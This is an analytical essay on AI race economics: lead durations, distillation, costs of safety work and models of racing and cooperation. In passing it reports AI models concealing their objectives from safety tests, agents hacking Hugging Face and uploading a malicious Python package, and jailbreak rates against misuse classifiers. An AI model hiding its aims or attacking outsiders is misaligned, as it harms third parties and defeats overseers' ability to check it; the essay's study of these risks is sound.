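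Courts can collect no more than a company is worth, so Anthropic's high valuation helps a little, because it can pay for far more damage than a start-up and has more to lose. Courts can also decide whether a developer may safely refuse a powerful customer. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but in September an appeals court upheld a supply-chain designation by two votes to one. If that ruling stands, other developers may conclude that limiting how their models are used is expensive.

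**Public opinion** works more slowly but can reach every company at once. Martin thinks the alarm of September built up over time, as more scientists gave warnings and more people saw what AI could do. Voters can turn that alarm into limits on construction. Share prices fell in November partly on worries that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). This slowdown would hold back all American developers together, as a common rule would, but it would not apply in China or make any developer more careful.

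## How much being first is worth and how long a lead lasts

If rivalry is the main reason developers hurry, how much they hurry should depend on what the winner gets and how long it lasts. The AI race has at least three prizes. A developer can win customers, or a research lead that grows because its better model also does better research. The developer, or the state behind it, can also win a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

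### Customers, research and domination

Market share can last because customers' money pays for computing power, which makes the next model better. Todd (2026) calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

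Cheap rivals reduce this prize. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said that alternatives can cost up to 50 times less. A leader can charge a high price only for work that cheaper models cannot yet do. The two-developer game was a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage of arriving first was 6 and a stag hunt when it was 2. Commercial leads that last only months suggest an advantage closer to 2, although a few months with a weaker model may have cost Anthropic billions.

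A research lead can last if a better model speeds up the work on its successor. It shrinks if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if rivals copy the improvements. Nobody yet knows which of these effects will be stronger once AI does most of the research.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz quotes a definition of it as an advantage large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This is the only one of the three prizes that could be permanent, because the winner could stop everyone else from catching up. Until the winner does so, a rival could still find a countermeasure or steal the model. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived. A leader might not know it had the advantage, because AI is much harder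 to count than missiles or aircraft.

Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: (1) an AI that gives decisive advantage is possible, (2) it would be good for the United States to have it first, (3) the United States could build it soon enough to justify the cost, and (4) trying to build it is still the best policy given how rivals would respond. Advocates usually argue for the fourth claim and assume the other three.

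The third claim is the least certain. Mateusz points out that an AI could be capable enough to destabilise civilisation without being reliable enough to let one country rule the others. A race to build such an AI could leave both sides worse off even if neither lost control of it.

### How long leads have lasted

People usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one. The research group Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch's data also show how quickly the leading American developers match each other. The table lists each model that led the index between August 2025 and March 2026, along with the first model from a different developer to score at least as high.

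| Leading model | Released | First match by another developer | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | same day |
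| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | none by 19 May | more than 75 days |

The median is 23 days. Epoch's uncertainty range for each score spans about ten points, while successive leaders differ by less than four, so the table cannot show who was ahead on a given day. It does suggest that no American developer stayed clearly ahead of the others for long. Release dates can also mislead, because developers keep stronger models in-house.

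Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was shrinking because much of the progress now comes after a model's release, for instance from further training.

The lag also depends on the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models released in the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyberattack skills, but the best open models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind. By Epoch's measure, the gap in these skills was 6 to 7 months in October.

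Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that were not public, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions in those two.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, looked much closer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's five-week-old Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 also came third in an outside ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis, so its results were not just due to Moonshot choosing favourable tests. By late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat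 as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, but a small percentage can represent months of progress. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a difference of about 4%. An American model had passed 151.6 five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, and at that pace a gain of 6.6 points would take nearly six months.

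Developers seem to be good at fixing their weaknesses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that 10 of 12 developers improved most in the categories where they had been furthest behind the frontier. Part of this may be a statistical effect, since an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one. Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt that a lead in one skill, such as coding, will last.

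### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. In June, Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into working attacks, but that its practical advantage at finding flaws was unclear.

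Being seven months ahead of the trend did not give Anthropic a seven-month lead over its rivals. The trend is the expected capability of the best model, and a rival can exceed it too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI describes the improvements in that model and Anthropic's as among the largest it has seen in cyber capability. If Anthropic had a substantial lead over OpenAI in these skills, it lasted weeks, judging by the public record.

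The lead over models that anyone can download lasted longer. In May Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Moonshot released K3 only ten weeks later, which Axios took as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But K3's strong general results did not carry over fully to hacking. In October the best open model in Epoch's cyber tests was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it was still 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. That is at the short end of Amodei's estimate and puts GLM-5.3 roughly at the frontier of March or April, close to Mythos Preview and possibly still below it.

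By then Anthropic had made the same class of capability widely available by launching Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An open model has no such protection once people have downloaded it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied when asked again. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

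This kind of lead is most useful as time to prepare. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview had about half a year to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model without safeguards. Anthropic did not need to stay ahead of OpenAI, as long as OpenAI also kept safeguards on its model. The value of the lead therefore depended more on how long the weakest safeguards held than on which company was first.

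### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay close to them. It could invent better methods, but the leaders also have excellent researchers and can run more experiments. Copying the leaders' methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers followed with similar models within months.

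Researchers carry ideas between companies when they change jobs, and others can reconstruct a method from published papers or simply from knowing that it works. Leaders also read followers' papers and hire their staff, so this sharing of ideas narrows the gap between them less than one might expect. Even a follower that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models during that time.

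Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, mainly helps followers. It takes surprisingly little data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments), and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Results depend on the student's size. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, a student of similar size scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 28.9%. Students can also do well on the tests they trained for and worse elsewhere. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation could shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times over, but probably not remove it.

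On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

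K3 is evidence for the second opinion. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that distillation contributed relatively little to K3 at most, and he credits Moonshot's skill at scaling up known methods. Neither side has published data that would settle the question, and the companies that know most about it have a stake in the answer.

Falling costs help followers even if they don't copy the leader. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering 75% of questions correctly on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. A capability that only the richest customers can afford today may be cheap enough for almost anyone next year.

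### What holds followers back

Computing power is the largest obstacle for Chinese AI developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) finds that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That compares only two sites, so the national gap could be larger or smaller. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

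A rough calculation suggests that a follower with equally good algorithms but always a tenth of the leader's chips would lag by 8 to 11 months, which indicates how much of China's lag the shortage of chips could explain. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.5 to 10 a year, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Together, these trends multiply what a developer can do with its computers by 12 to 33 a year, and the follower's lag is the time they take to produce a tenfold gain.

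That is close to the lag of seven or eight months that Epoch and CAISI measured. A tenfold shortage of chips could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if Chinese developers' algorithms are as good as the Americans'. Chinese developers probably got some of those algorithms from American work.

Secrecy also slows followers down, because they can't distil a model they can't access. A developer can limit its strongest model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this gives up revenue that pays for the computing power behind its lead. Epoch expects the gap between China and the United States to narrow only a little over the next two or three years. It adds that automated research could widen the gap even if China's share of computing power stays the same, because the leaders can run more copies of better models.

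### A three-month lead when AI does the research

Whether automated research widens a lead depends partly on how much a better model speeds up further research. Suppose two developers have equal resources, and neither copies the other. Each has a capability C, which grows at the rate

dC/dt = r·C^ε.

The exponent ε is an elasticity, so if capability rises by 1%, research produces improvements ε% faster. Let r be 11.6% a month, so that capability would double in six months if its growth rate stayed constant. The follower starts with a capability of 1, which the leader reached three months earlier.

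| Elasticity ε | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, at the start | The same multiple after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 5.3 |

When ε is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than better models can offset it, and the gap in capability closes. When ε is 1, the gap stays the same. When ε is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next and the gap widens. At ε = 1.5, the formula gives infinite capability within a year and a half, so no real elasticity could stay that high for long.

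The lead is three months in every row because the follower makes the same progress three months later. Recursive self-improvement alone changes how much the leader can do in that time, but it does not lengthen the lead. Three months could therefore matter little in an ordinary product market and a great deal during very rapid progress.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same three cases to define a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if developers add no more staff or chips. They estimate that this would require each additional point on Epoch's index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. On these numbers, the feedback loop is still too weak to widen the gap by itself. But the estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the researchers call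 it back-of-the-envelope.

They also expect "growth spurts". AI may quickly improve the parts of model-building where results are easy to check, then stall when those parts reach their limits and the rest becomes the bottleneck. A leader could pull away, then slow down just as the follower's own spurt began.

A developer may also find it hard to tell whether its lead will compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, borrowed from epidemiology. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects fade. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast while the number is still below 1. METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving at twice its earlier pace therefore doesn't show that the company's lead will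 compound.

The leader can lengthen its lead in months only with an advantage that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same capability, such as more chips. The follower can shorten the lead by copying. The next table keeps ε at 1 and gives the lead as the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability through its own research.

| Conditions | Lead at the start | Lead after 12 months |
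|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, no copying | 3 months | 3 months |
| Leader 1.5 times as fast, no copying | 3 months | 9 months |
| Equal speed, copying removes 10% of the remaining lead each month | 3 months | 0.8 months |
| Leader 1.5 times as fast, with the same copying | 3 months | 4.4 months |

In the last row the lead approaches five months and stays there. Each month the leader gains half a month by being faster, and the follower recovers a tenth of the lead by copying, so the two balance at five. If the leader is m times as fast and copying removes a share c of the lead each month, the lead settles at

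(m − 1)/c.

This could explain why, for years, the measured lags have remained a matter of months despite a large difference in computing power. It also implies that the leader can double its lead from five months to ten by either raising its speed from 1.5 to 2 times the follower's own speed or cutting copying from 10% to 5% a month.

### What a short or leaky lead allows

Of these two ways to double the lead, only speeding up the leader also speeds up the follower. Once the lead has settled, copying keeps the follower moving at the leader's pace. If the leader speeds up from 1.5 to 2, the follower eventually moves a third faster as well, and both reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Reducing copying gives the leader the same ten-month lead without making anyone faster. A country that wants a longer lead should therefore tighten security and restrict access to its models before it tries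 to go faster.

Theft and copying also weaken the case for racing, because a three-month advantage is unlikely to bring lasting domination if rivals can get the model or its methods before the winner has turned the model into weapons and factories. The case for racing is strongest if ε is well above 1 and the leader can prevent copying. Advocates need evidence for both conditions, but at present Cunningham and colleagues' estimate counts against the first, and the US government's own complaints about distillation count against the second.

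A careful leader can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. That is a very short time for a single American company, since its rivals have typically matched a new leading model in 23 days. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks may already have set it back by more than a typical lead. If all American developers paused together, they could pause for longer, because their lead over China is longer.

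How much time that would give them depends on where Chinese progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that strategists should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish the capabilities China builds with its own chips, researchers and data from those it gets from American work through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and, above all, distillation. An American pause would slow only the progress that comes from American work.

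*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. For this to hold in the paper's model, the follower must initially get 81% of its progress from the leader's work. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, and the follower must rely on its own slower research. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

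Gan's equations also imply that the leader could gain about eight months by preventing copying completely. If no knowledge reached the follower, catching up would take about 20 months instead of 12. That gain is longer than any delay the AI Futures Project expects from Amodei's legal waiting period.

A leader is more likely to keep its lead by slowing down than by stopping. On Gan's numbers, when both have the same capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. A leader moving slightly faster than that, at about a seventh of its full speed, would always keep at least a small lead, because copying alone cannot take the follower past it. But this result depends on the 81% share, which nobody has measured. If K3 is as home-grown as Lambert believes, the true share is probably lower, and the leader could not stop for as long or slow down as much without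 losing its lead.

If an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei hopes, protecting American models from theft and distillation could provide much of that time without an agreement with China. But Lifland thinks the work will take many years, in which case even 20 months would be far too short.

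## What safety work costs a developer

A developer whose lead lasts a few weeks can do only so much safety work, so it matters what that work requires. It takes testing time before release, computing power, staff, and safeguards that run on every request. It can also reduce a model's capability during training and lose the developer revenue when it refuses customers or withholds models. Developers don't report these amounts in a standard form, so most of the figures come from company statements, accounts and leaks.

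### Testing before release

The clearest public figures on testing time come from testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. One tester had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible for dangers that already have a test, but people still need time to find new ones.

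The public figures for 2026 measure delays, which are not quite the same as time spent testing. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, as Constantin reports, but it spent part of that time letting selected organisations repair their software. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a 14-day waiting period that limits how Anthropic uses a new model in research, not when it releases the model.

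Testing before release mainly costs a developer sales. It doesn't have to slow research, because the developer can use the model internally during the tests. Anthropic's accounts suggest an upper limit on the cost. Its revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 13% a month. If all of that growth had come from new models, releasing every model a month later would have lowered revenue by about 12%, or $650 million a month. The true cost is smaller, because revenue also grows when new customers start using existing models.

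A week of testing may also reveal less than it used to. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*). A developer that wants the same confidence in each new model may therefore have to test each one for longer than the last.

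### Computing power and staff

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects the best estimates of how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic's accounts imply that at most 38% of its spending on computing power in 2025 served paying customers, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's computing bill in 2024 and half in 2025, according to outside estimates. None of these figures separates out safety research. The 5% share for safety in Gan's models is an assumption, and nobody outside the companies knows how close it is to the real figure.

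In the best-known pledge, OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team doing this work, that OpenAI never delivered it. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the share of its computing power going to this work would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, a fifth of the 2023 total would have been about 2% of the total by mid-2025 and 0.6% a year later. A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

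Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what happens if a developer raises safety research from 5% to about 15% of its computing power, taking all of the increase from the computing power that serves customers. Over an 18-month takeoff, customers lose about two months' worth of normal service. Dangerous capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer instead uses more than a third of its computing power for safety at the start and less later, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss of service. Early safety research helps more because it makes every later stage less dangerous.

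The developer could also take the computing power from capability research. For the same loss to customers, it would cut research's share from 50% to 41% and reach the most dangerous capabilities about five weeks later, with a 55% probability of catastrophe. This assumes that the company can't switch its research chips to serving customers once the takeoff is over. If it can, customers lose more from a delay, and they would lose less if the developer took the computing power from them instead.

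In either case, society loses less if computing power for safety comes from research rather than customers once research uses more than 64% of the total, because losing one percentage point then slows research less. Anthropic's figure of at least 73% exceeds that, though it includes free users and internal use. But Gan's calculation is for a single regulated developer. In a race, five weeks of delay also lowers a developer's chance of winning, so the developer has a reason to take the computing power from customers even when taking it from research would be better for society.

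A company can also easily announce a large safety budget, but outsiders will find it harder to check. Legitimate safety research sometimes makes models more capable, so a company can call much of its ordinary work safety research without lying.

Figures on staff are even scarcer. Anthropic's revenue per employee implies a workforce of roughly 5,000 to 10,000, so the 100 or more people it moved to safety work in November made up 1% to 2% of its staff. This excludes people who already worked on safety. The move could still significantly set back the company's other work if those people were among its best researchers.

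### Safeguards that run on every request

The drawbacks of misuse safeguards are the best measured of any safety work, and they have shrunk quickly. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. In January 2025, Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get round the model's training. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

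*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that a version published a year later added only about 1% to the computing cost. It is cheaper because a very light check screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers did not find a method that defeated it in every case.

For a company that spends 27% of its computing budget on paying customers, a 23.7% overhead on their requests would take up about 6% of the whole budget, and a 1% overhead would take up less than 0.3%. When the overhead is only 1%, competition is a poor excuse for leaving the safeguard out. However, the overhead figures come from the company that built the system, and they cover a narrow kind of misuse that a classifier can recognise from the text. They don't include the cost of making sure that a model has no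 harmful aims of its own.

### Refused customers and withheld models

In February 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is small compared with the $16.3 billion Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, but the loss mattered more in 2025, when the company made the decision and was much smaller. The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody can observe what those customers would have spent.

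Refusing the Pentagon's terms put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. Losing other customers could cost more. A developer can't know in advance what a refusal will cost, because that depends on how its other customers and the government respond.

A developer that withholds a model loses the revenue it would have earned, minus whatever customers spend on the developer's older models instead. Even Anthropic may not know how much it lost by restricting Mythos. It restricted the model because of its hacking ability, so selling it freely might also have led to expensive incidents, and serving it would have required scarce computing power.

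### Capability lost in training

An "alignment tax" or "safety tax" is researchers' term for the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer. The tax has been close to zero when large models are given ordinary training in good behaviour. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of school and professional exams before OpenAI trained it on human feedback, and 74.0% after. An Anthropic team found in 2022 that similar training made small models worse at standard language tasks but large ones slightly better.

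Reasoning models can lose more ability from safety training. In the 2025 paper *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues trained such models to refuse harmful requests and found that they became worse at reasoning. Training on bare refusals did much more damage than training on examples in which the model reasoned its way to a safe answer, so better methods can remove part of the loss.

None of these experiments measures the alignment tax for a superintelligence. Today's training makes a model more helpful and less offensive at the same time, and customers want both. A developer might one day have to choose between a system it understands and a more capable one it doesn't, and the tax could then be very large.

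### When a competitor will pay the price

How much safety a competitor is willing to buy also depends on its position in the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper, model two states competing to deploy a risky technology:

1. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level.
2. Each state waits or deploys. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better.
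3. The more powerful the version, the better a state's chance of winning, but the higher the risk of a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.
4. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1. A disaster gives both of them −1.

A simplified calculation shows when a state that is behind will gamble. Let δ be the chance that deploying now causes a disaster, and σ the chance that the technology simply fails. If the leader is sure to win otherwise, waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −δ − σe. The laggard therefore deploys if

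e(1 − σ) > δ.

If the laggard catches up, it has an even chance of winning, so it loses only half as much by waiting. It can also get the same performance from a version it understands better, with a smaller risk of disaster, δ′. It then deploys if e(1 − σ)/2 is greater than δ′.

Suppose the technology fails 60% of the time, and the risk of disaster is 10% for a state that is behind and 1% for one that has caught up.

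| Enmity | The laggard while behind | Either state once they are level | Effect of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Deploys at 10% risk | Deploys at 1% risk | Less danger |
| 0.2 | Waits | Deploys at 1% risk | More danger |
| 0.04 | Waits | Waits | None |

This complicates the lesson of *Racing to the Precipice*, where a closer race made the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who gives up when hopelessly behind but, when a little closer, may see that cutting a corner is the only way to win. In the example, if the technology failed 80% of the time instead of 60%, even a laggard with an enmity of 0.3 would wait. Helping a competitor catch up therefore reduces the danger if the competitor is already desperate and capable enough to gamble, but increases it if the competitor would otherwise have stayed out.

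States' choices also depend on how severe the trade-off between safety and performance is. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% they do so only when neither is ahead, and above 20% they never do so before mastering the technology. Making a technology safer can therefore tempt states to use it earlier, which may cancel some of the benefit.

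Lower enmity never increases the danger in this model. But the model assumes that losing the race is always better than a shared disaster, so it doesn't apply to a government that would rather risk catastrophe than see its rival win. The model's states also know each other's level and spend nothing on research, so their position is clearer than any real developer's.

### Cheaper computing and subsidies

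A government could try to make safety cheaper for developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effect of changing the price of computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises the developer's chance of winning the race but can also make its system harder to keep safe.

Three numbers decide the outcome. Safety improves with the computing power spent on it at a rate α, and performance does so at a rate β. The third number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

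2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of four to one. If θ is 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending raises the chance to 83%. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 74%, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it. Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical developers safer only if α is greater than θβ. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. The small alignment tax on today's chatbots suggests a low value, but θ could rise as models become harder to understand.

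A very large subsidy to a single developer makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, because it gives the developer more power to race without freeing it from competition. If one developer is better at turning computing power into performance and the trade-off between safety and performance is fairly steep, subsidising that developer is safer than helping its rival catch up.

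Subsidising the most cautious developer helps if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. It can backfire if the developer is cautious because it expects a disaster to do more harm than its rival does, since the rival may respond by taking less care over safety. Investors and customers who back a somewhat more careful company could have the same effect. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many sets of values but did not prove them in general. The result for very large subsidies fails if developers value speed for its own sake, as companies with investors to satisfy probably do.

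The subsidy in this model is for computing power, which a developer can use for either safety or capability research. Even if the subsidy paid only for safety research, a developer could move its own computing power from safety to capability research. A subsidy would therefore need a verifiable condition, such as a minimum level of safety.

### Whether safety pays for itself

Some people think safety work costs a developer little on balance, because safe models are also more reliable, win customers' trust and cause fewer expensive incidents. The small alignment tax supports this view, as does investors' reaction when Anthropic delayed its next model to work on safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. But shares move for many reasons, and the delay was short.

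Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic would have good reason to advertise that willingness if it believed that investors saw safety as a source of profit.

Whether safety is profitable depends on who is harmed when it fails and whether they can see the risk in advance. However much a safeguard benefits everyone else, a company has a commercial reason to buy it only if customers will pay more for it or it saves the company from a loss.

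| Failure | Who suffers most | Does preventing it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or broken code | The customer, usually soon | Yes |
| An agent that deletes a customer's files | The customer, at once | Yes |
| An agent that attacks another company | Outsiders who never bought the model | Partly, through scandal and lost time |
| Help with a biological weapon | The public | Rarely, since customers notice only the refusals |
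| A model with hidden harmful aims | Everyone | No, unless the aims show early |

The summer's incidents fall in the middle of the table. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Gangwar reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library where Python programmers download code. The victims were mostly outsiders, but some of the harm reached the developers too. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic is using its delay to develop new protections. An incident has this effect when it is public, traceable to one company and small enough for the company to survive.

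A catastrophe would meet none of the conditions that make this feedback useful. It might happen only once, with no earlier loss to learn from, and it would hurt careful companies as much as the careless one. A developer has a reason to avoid its own destruction, but it counts only its own share of the damage. Developers' record on safety is consistent with this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that when the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers in the summer of 2025 on how well they had prepared for existential risks, Anthropic got the best grade, a D.

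Customers reward models that look well behaved, so commercial pressure can favour training that hides a danger instead of removing it. If training removes the faults customers can see but leaves the model's aims unchanged, the company earns as much trust as if it had fixed the aims, and the danger is harder to detect. Reliability and safety are therefore most closely linked while models are too weak to hide their faults, and Anthropic already warns that its models are getting better at hiding theirs.

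## Whether a joint slowdown can hold

A developer that would lose overall by taking more precautions against catastrophe has little reason to take them unless its rivals do the same. A voluntary pledge to slow down fails in Gan's model, where developers cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, developers can react, and a slowdown can sometimes hold without government intervention.

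### Two companies that can react to each other

The model has two companies and four rules:

1. Each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).
2. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than a racing company.
3. There is no danger while both companies stay within what safety knowledge can handle. Once either goes beyond it, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both companies' profits for good.
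4. A company's profits rise with its own capability, at a rate α, and fall as its rival's capability grows, at a rate β.

"Pacing" in this model means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does. Suppose the companies discount future profits by 10% a year (r = 0.10), their profits grow by 6% a year if both race (α − β = 0.06), and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed (g = 0.5). For simplicity, let the yearly hazard λ be the same however far the companies go beyond safety. As multiples of one year's present profit, the companies are then worth

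both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.07 = 14.3

both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.04 + λ).

Racing raises annual profit growth by three percentage points, but it adds a yearly chance λ of losing everything. Both companies therefore prefer joint pacing once λ exceeds 3%.

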